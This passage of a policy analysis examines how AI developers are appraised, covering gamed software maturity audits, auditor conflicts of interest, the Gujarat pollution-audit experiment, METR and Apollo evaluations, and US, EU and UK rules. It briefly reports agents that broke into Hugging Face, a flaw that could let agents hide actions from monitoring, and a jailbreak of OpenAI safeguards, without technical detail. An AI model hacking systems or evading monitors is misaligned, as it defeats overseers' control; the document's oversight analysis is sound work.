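Preparing for an appraisal can also improve practice. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this happens when C_vh is negative, meaning that work on the visible control reduces the effort needed for the hidden one. Complete records of prompt changes could have this effect, because an engineer investigating a strange alert can quickly see what changed that day. Preparation also helped Anthropic, which discovered its fourth security incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

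Coaching makes the interviews less informative, because the assessor can't tell which answers come from experience. But it isn't proof that a company is weak. Constant's rehearsed developers worked for a good company, and a nervous manager may prepare staff just as a competent student revises for an exam.

An appraisal that developers have gamed may still help separate strong suppliers from weak ones. Suppose 80% of strong developers and 40% of weak ones would pass an honest appraisal, and coaching raises those figures to 95% and 70%. A pass becomes weaker evidence, because strong developers were twice as likely to pass as weak ones and are now only about 1.4 times as likely. But a failure becomes stronger evidence, since weak developers are now six times as likely to fail as strong ones, up from three times.

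Koch describes a survey of 89 applications by Reasoning, a company that inspects code automatically. Applications from companies claiming a CMM level had about as many defects as the rest, and those from companies claiming Level 5 had the highest defect rate. But when Reasoning sent the code back for repair, only the companies claiming a level improved theirs. The companies had reported their own levels, so some claims may have been false, but those claiming a level were still better at fixing known problems. That difference could matter more than the initial defect count to a buyer who will depend on a supplier for years.

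### What makes gaming harder

Surprise sampling takes little effort and counters several of these routes at once. If four of a developer's 20 teams are badly run, an assessor who picks five teams at random has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. If the developer first draws up a shortlist of ten that leaves those four out, the chance is zero. Naming interviewees at the last minute, as Constant did, makes coaching harder because managers have to coach everyone. However, the assessor needs a complete list to sample from, and a team outside the agreed scope won't be on it.

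Confidential interviews can reveal what the records leave out. CMM appraisers interviewed project managers and developers confidentially, but several members of the appraisal team usually worked for the company being appraised. One lead appraiser told Koch that these insiders were torn between being objective and getting the level their employer wanted. An AI developer's staff would have more reason to speak freely if everyone else in the room worked for the assessor. The manager of a three-person team may still guess who said what, so written protection from retaliation matters too. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 their highest marks for such protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

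Outcome data is harder to improve through rehearsal than appraisal results are. The Defense Contract Management Agency's figures showed the department that higher levels weren't associated with better cost or schedule performance, which no appraisal could have shown. For AI developers, the equivalent data would be incidents, how long they took to fix and what share the developer found itself. Serious incidents are rare and careful companies detect more of them, so this evidence will build up slowly and can't replace checks on controls.

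Changing the criteria makes it harder to cram. When the institute replaced the 1987 questionnaire with a detailed model and trained appraisers in 1991, Martak warned his managers that with a good lead appraiser "you can't fake it out". But buyers can then no longer compare this year's results with last year's. An assessor could avoid this by keeping the criteria fixed and varying which controls it examines closely. In the example of the safety team, a developer that thought approvals and alerts equally likely to be checked would do best to split its 100 hours evenly. Varying the controls examined works for a control that assessors have ignored, but not for one they cannot measure.

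Penalties for false statements deter outright lies, such as the Chicago supplier's invented Level 4 or the fabricated reports that Delve's accuser alleges and Delve denies. They don't deter true statements with a narrow scope, and they can encourage vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In response, a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less.

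SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions from before and after the law took effect in January 2026 and found that developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before and 67% after, although eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its policy revisions, but not of the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. A buyer can get much the same information by saving the framework when it signs a contract and comparing it with the current version at each renewal.

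## Who pays the assessors, and who checks them?

The executive who asked "How much for a Level 2?" found an appraiser willing to sell one. Most of the pressure on assessors is subtler. A harsh report helps buyers, but under an issuer-pays arrangement the assessor depends on the developer for both this year's fee and next year's contract.

### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, unless it reports something embarrassing. Leniency is then worth up to $5 million. Call this benefit B. If p is the chance that someone exposes the lenient report, and L is what exposure would cost the assessor, leniency pays when

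B > pL

If a dishonest assessor had a 5% chance of being exposed, it would have to stand to lose more than $100 million for honesty to pay better. If regular inspections raised the chance to 50%, $10 million would be enough. Many assessors are honest for other reasons, but a developer who wants a good result will look for the ones who aren't.

Assessors are supposed to risk large losses, through liability and damage to their reputation, if they give a bad appraisal. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came out. But the policy analyst Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that FTX's accountants faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided killing off large accounting firms because so few are left. If developers choose their own assessors, a reputation for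 being easy to please may also win an assessor more business.

With accreditation, assessors can lose the right to work, and inspecting their files makes poor work more likely to be detected. After Enron, the US Congress created a non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

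### Credit ratings before 2008

Official recognition and a reputation to protect weren't enough to keep credit rating agencies independent of the banks that paid them. Before the financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. According to Scholl, penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas an agency that refused the business would have lost market share immediately.

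Scholl is arguing for a position, but some research supports it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt packages more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

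These studies compare existing ratings, so something other than payment could explain part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the payment arrangement, someone would have to change it for some companies and not others.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues did this with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court ruling had required plants there with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

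The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to carry out. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements.

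The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of the plants under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
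- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants carried on as before. Near the end, the engineers also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings. The first row is calculated from the regression estimates.

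| | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely passed 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Auditors also understated pollution levels by 0.30 standard deviations on average under the old rules, and the reform removed nearly 70% of that bias. Auditors who cheated tended to report a number just under the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Some still did this under the new rules.

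Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by better auditors moving to the new scheme. The old arrangement seems to have made otherwise capable firms dishonest.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense because the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than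 tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

The pollution result is less robust than the reporting result. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of it, and capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. However, the researchers had other evidence that the readings were real.

The researchers also can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as one package. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they weren't randomised. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the money or passed some back to the plant. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures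 far from definitive.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part of the reform to copy. Developers could pay into a pool as easily as they pay assessors directly, and a fee that covers the cost of the work gives assessors one less reason to cut corners.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same measurements. The whole field of AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom and was interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These organisations are also specialised. A biology evaluator can't easily take over an assessment of how a company monitors its agents, so a lottery might have only two or three candidates. Assessors also need months to learn how a frontier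 developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings such as financial auditing, and these would suit AI too.

Back-checks worked because two engineers using the same equipment at the same outlet should get roughly the same number. Some findings about AI developers can be checked the same way. A second assessor could repeat an attack test on a saved copy of the model, draw another sample of sandbox alerts or check again whether a test environment can reach the internet. But METR's view that the risk from Anthropic's models was low is a judgement. If a second team disagreed, the disagreement alone wouldn't show which team had been lenient.

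The small number of AI appraisals also weakens back-checks. If engineers had a 20% chance of checking each plant visit in Gujarat, an auditor who faked visits to ten plants had an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). At the same rate, an AI assessor with two clients a year would have only a 36% chance, so a regulator would need to check a much larger share of the work, perhaps all of it.

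Honest reporting changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Without comparable consequences, more accurate appraisals of AI developers would still help buyers choose, but the developers might not improve much.

### Evaluators that take no fee

METR has gone further than the Gujarat reformers and takes no payment from the companies. It says it is funded by donations and a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR doesn't seem to be short of money, since its *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. But it has to compete with developers for staff. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab.

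NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with developers. METR also works out of a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

The effects are visible in METR's pilot study of agents inside four developers. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for challenging the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is often good editing, but avoiding comparisons is more of a loss because buyers need them to choose between suppliers. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards next time. Few commercial assessors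 have been this open about how their clients affect them.

An assessor that takes no fee from the developer still depends on it for access, which the developer can refuse. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The three done without company involvement all concern Chinese models that anyone can download and test without permission. An evaluator can't examine how OpenAI or Anthropic uses an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

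Commercial firms are entering the market with more familiar conflicts of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to NPR, Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, which the two firms' press releases about the evaluation did not mention. Accenture therefore has a financial interest in those tools selling well, though its evaluators may still do excellent work.

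### Time, access and the right to publish

Evaluators often get too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four, so it narrowed its assessment. The voluntary standard AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff helped write, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

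Even a government evaluator can lack the time or access it needs. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that could get any request past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. A buyer who knew only that the institute had tested the safeguards might well have assumed it had tested the released version.

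The terms for publishing an evaluation vary a lot, even at one developer. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. METR did disclose these terms at the top of the post.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently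 disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's.

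Other terms are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an assessor's. Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

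In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the access Apollo had received. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that it covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how serious the restriction is. Nightingale, a safety non-profit, thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

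Apollo's right to report what it could not determine matters a good deal. A developer has less reason to restrict access if the assessor can publish "we could not tell, because we did not see the training data". If an assessor can publish only its findings, readers may mistake a lack of bad news for good news.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

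Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody told him exactly what he had done wrong. The three researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. All three believe OpenAI really dismissed them for pressing it on safety.

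OpenAI denies this. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company says that it fired no one for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It has not said publicly what else happened. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that an OpenAI research manager told staff he fully agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which centred on keeping models' written reasoning open to inspection.

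The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI needs rules on confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But the dismissals could make assessments worse even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

The November agreements make the rules clearer, but they let Apollo discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees. OpenAI picks these employees, although Apollo can propose names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*. This protects the authorised employees but doesn't help an engineer who has noticed a problem and isn't among them. OpenAI could partly fix this by stating in writing what any employee may tell an assessor and promising not to punish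 anyone who stays within those limits.

### Licensing assessors or assigning them

The leading proposals for changing this market disagree mainly about whether the developer should still choose.

Fathom wants the government to license "independent verification organisations". Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar idea in 2023. As Scholl summarises it, the government would set standards for outcomes, such as how much harm is acceptable, and leave the organisations to work out how to test for them. Taking part would be voluntary, and a developer certified by a licensed organisation would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. An organisation that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this separates technical facts from political decisions. It would also let testing methods improve faster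 than legislation can.

Scholl objects that organisations competing for developers' business would do the minimum the government required, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Hadfield and Clark's version would at least let the organisation penalise a developer, but in Fathom's, by Scholl's account, it couldn't impose any meaningful penalty without cutting off its own income. The threat of losing its licence is also a weak check on an organisation when the danger is a rare disaster, because a lenient one could collect fees for years before anything went wrong, much as rating agencies did with mortgage debt.

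Assigning assessors at random would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition meant to improve testing. This is only partly right, because auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients but still competed on accuracy, since the bonus went to those whose readings best matched the back-checks. An AI scheme could similarly give more work to assessors whose findings held up when someone repeated the test. It would reward innovation only in tests that a second team can repeat, but that is still better than rewarding speed.

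*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) comes much closer to the Gujarat model. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What keeps the assessor honest |
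|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certification | The developer | The developer | Reputation and accreditation |
| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | The developer and evaluator agree | Donors | Reputation and disclosed conflicts |
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The threat of losing the licence |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through a common fund | Accreditation and government oversight |
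| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Back-checks and pay for accuracy |

The clearinghouse deals most directly with the conflict of interest, but companies would choose whether to pay its fees. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor might stop paying, and a clearinghouse afraid of losing a large contributor would have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the assessors it was meant to replace. Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the worst cases. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

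Government control carries a risk too, because whoever controlled the clearinghouse could send a hostile auditor to a disfavoured company. The proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. Assigning auditors at random from an accredited list would limit this risk, provided that politics stayed out of the accreditation.

Audit firms are asking for rules too. The White House accord of September 2026, in which developers agreed to outside assessments, doesn't define who is qualified to carry them out. Desai of Schellman wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors have an interest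 in such rules, since strict entry requirements would favour established firms over new ones. But undercutting does happen in at least one market, as the price of an audit in Gujarat shows.

Desai also asks assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins. Disclosure would take little effort. Under such a rule, Anthropic's customers would have learned about Accenture's other business with the company from the announcement.

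## How do government buyers and regulators use appraisals of AI developers?

As of December 2026, US agencies don't need an outside appraisal of an AI developer before buying its models. They rely mostly on their own tests and on documents the supplier writes about itself, although security schemes such as FedRAMP still apply. Regulators have gone a little further. Six large companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, and an EU code of practice commits its signatories to outside evaluation of their most capable models.

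### What federal agencies have to ask for

The basic rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025. It requires agencies to test what bidders offer, as far as practicable, before choosing a bidder.

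For an independent test, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The supplier should have no access to the data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in use. An agency buying a tool to sort benefit claims could hold back 500 old claims, have each bidder's system sort them, and compare the results with its staff's decisions. A bidder can't prepare its model for claims it has never seen, so this test is much harder to game than a public benchmark.

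The contract must let the agency repeat its evaluation regularly, perhaps every quarter, and the supplier must provide the time and access. If the agency lets the supplier do the testing, it must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. OMB also encourages agencies to make suppliers meet a performance standard before they release a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. This helps keep test results current.

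M-25-22 covers process in much less detail. The contract must describe how the supplier tests its system, but an agency could follow the whole memo without learning who approves a release or whether anyone reads the supplier's security alerts. OMB does not require an outside appraisal of the supplier or explain how to weigh one. The nearest equivalent is the authorisation to operate, in which an agency official accepts a system's security risks. The memo exempts national security systems, so it does not cover the AI on classified networks that Senator Warren asked about.

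A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an order by President Trump that large language models bought by the government must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
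- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency that needs more reassurance can ask about system prompts, red teaming and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. For example, it could ask xAI for Grok's system prompt. OMB's list of items to ask about does not include who can change the prompt or who checks the change, which is what mattered when Grok went wrong in July 2025. OMB also tells agencies to request only information directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so the memo gives them little basis for asking about containment or misuse.

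Outside appraisal is absent from the memo too. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend those contracts only where practicable, though they should amend a contract before extending it.

The memo gives the supplier's documents some legal weight. It says agencies should label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. The label may also help the government under the False Claims Act, which covers only falsehoods that matter to a decision to pay. But an honest model card can still leave out whatever the developer didn't test. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

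### GSA accepts certificates as evidence about subcontractors

GSA's new contract clause comes closest to using appraisals. The agency issued it on September 28, 2026, effective October 19. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes into the model or comes out of it.

Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or integrator that may not control the model, so the main contractor must make its best efforts to vet the subcontractors that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor can show it has done so with statements from the subcontractors and existing FedRAMP, audit or certification materials. An outside appraisal is therefore acceptable evidence but not required.

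Neither that account nor *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, mentions a minimum scope or a maximum age for the certificate. Suppose an integrator sells an agency a coding assistant built on another company's model, and files the model developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of due diligence. If the certificate covers only a customer service chatbot, it provides almost no evidence about the coding assistant. A contracting officer would have to read the statement of scope to notice this.

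FedRAMP has a stronger role. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. Reports that a supplier already files under FedRAMP can also count as notice of an incident if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the June draft did not include this.

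A contractor's notices to the government may be more useful to a buyer than any certificate. The contractor must give 30 days' warning before adding or replacing a model. It must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it resolves the problem. The government may also run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. These requirements and powers still apply in the months after an appraisal ends. They do little about a developer's internal research, because the clause covers systems that handle government data, and an experimental agent in a research sandbox normally has none.

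### Europe, Britain and private buyers

Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses, last updated in March 2025 by a Commission-backed group of procurement specialists. The fuller version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, keep documentation and logs, and cooperate with an audit by the buyer or someone acting for it. The buyer can therefore choose and hire an outside assessor after signing, but the clauses don't require the supplier to be certified beforehand.

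UK procurement guidelines from 2020 advise buyers to assemble a team with varied skills, assess their data early and avoid systems that nobody can explain. They leave certificates optional. A government roadmap for the assurance market from September 2025 focuses on assessors' skills and professional standards, which is a sensible place to start if buyers can't yet tell good assessors from bad ones.

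| Rules | What the supplier provides | Outside appraisal of the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | Access for the agency's tests, and details of its own testing | Absent, apart from security authorisation |
| OMB M-26-04 | Policies, model cards, user guides and a feedback channel | Absent |
| GSA clause | Notices of changes and incidents, and proof of due diligence on subcontractors | Accepted as proof; FedRAMP is the default for outside services holding government data |
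| EU model clauses | Documentation, logs and cooperation with audits | The buyer may commission one |
| UK guidelines | Answers to the buyer's own questions | Optional |

The clearest cases of a government buyer requiring a maturity rating are still the older CMMI ones, such as the Medicare agency's demand for Level 3 on its payment systems. There is no comparable public record yet of government buyers requiring ISO/IEC 42001, AIM or AIUC-1. An agency could start giving points for them without new rules, since M-26-04 allows it to score suppliers' disclosures if the tender lists those disclosures as a factor.

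If a tender gives ten points out of 100 for "an AI management certificate", a company whose certificate covers only an unrelated chatbot gets all ten. The agency could instead give four points if the certificate covers the product on offer, three if the assessor sampled records over at least six months, and three if the bidder hands over the detailed findings. The company with the chatbot certificate could then earn at most six.

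There is even less evidence of how private buyers use appraisals. There don't seem to be good figures on how often today's AI buyers ask for the findings behind a certificate. Sales claims about "customer demand" for certificates are a poor substitute, because they include customers who only tick a box on a form as well as those who read the report.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred agreements with developers to legal requirements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's statement that nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing. The tests mainly measure models' hacking ability, and the order does not cover how developers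 are run.

On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with developers' controls. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on models that hack other systems to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Microsoft's chief executive, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

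The accord has four layers and originally had no dates. On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed on some dates. The statement about those dates lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
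| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

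This arrangement is familiar from finance, and its layers are in a sensible order. The board committee could matter most because directors can delay a release, which an outside evaluator can't. Directors who receive a written warning will also find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

The dates fit together less well, because a company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. CNA reports that the White House describes those standards as "internal", so each company may end up writing its own. An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" would then be testing whether they operate as the company designed them, not whether the design is any good. For example, if a company intends to read sandbox alerts only on weekdays and does so, its control works as intended even though weekend alerts go unread until Monday.

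In the same statement, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the auditor helps with the monitoring, it can't give an independent opinion on how well the monitoring works. This may just be loose drafting, but the contracts will have to settle whether the auditor takes part in the monitoring.

The accord leaves most of the design of the assessor market open. According to National Law Review, it does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test, what they must report or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

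A company could therefore hire a consulting firm it already does business with, give it two weeks, keep the report private and announce that it had met the commitment. Nothing suggests that any signatory plans to do this. But a buyer who hears in January that a developer "has an external auditor" will learn little from that unless the developer also discloses who the auditor is, what it may examine and whether it can publish.

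Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no legal penalties. The text anticipates that lawmakers might later turn the four layers into law. The deadlines are at least specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company announced its roadmap on time.

### External evaluation under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

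According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, signatories to the code commit to having qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks alongside their own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the company looked for qualified evaluators early and found none.

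The first exception relies on the developer's own comparison, and a small change to a model can matter a great deal if it affects behaviour nobody tested. The second exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce. However, it also means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement without anyone deciding to weaken it, much as a shortage of assessors helped to stall CMMC.

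The code requires signatories to write a risk management framework. It also requires outside evaluation, but this mostly covers models, so it is weak evidence about whether staff follow the framework.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Ultimately, it can restrict the model or fine the company.

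A developer can refuse METR or Apollo access with few consequences, but refusing the Commission can itself lead to a fine. The Commission's experts would also work for the regulator, not the developer. The Commission will probably use its power to demand access rarely, so the main effect may be on what developers choose to tell it beforehand.

### State laws and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. A developer's published framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These disclosures are still useful to buyers, because a developer that used no outside evaluators has to make that fairly clear.

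In June 2026, the sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, announced that they would amend the bills to work together and set standards for independent third-party assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The bills were still proposals at that point. Standards for assessors would help buyers outside California too, because an assessor is unlikely to use a worse method elsewhere.

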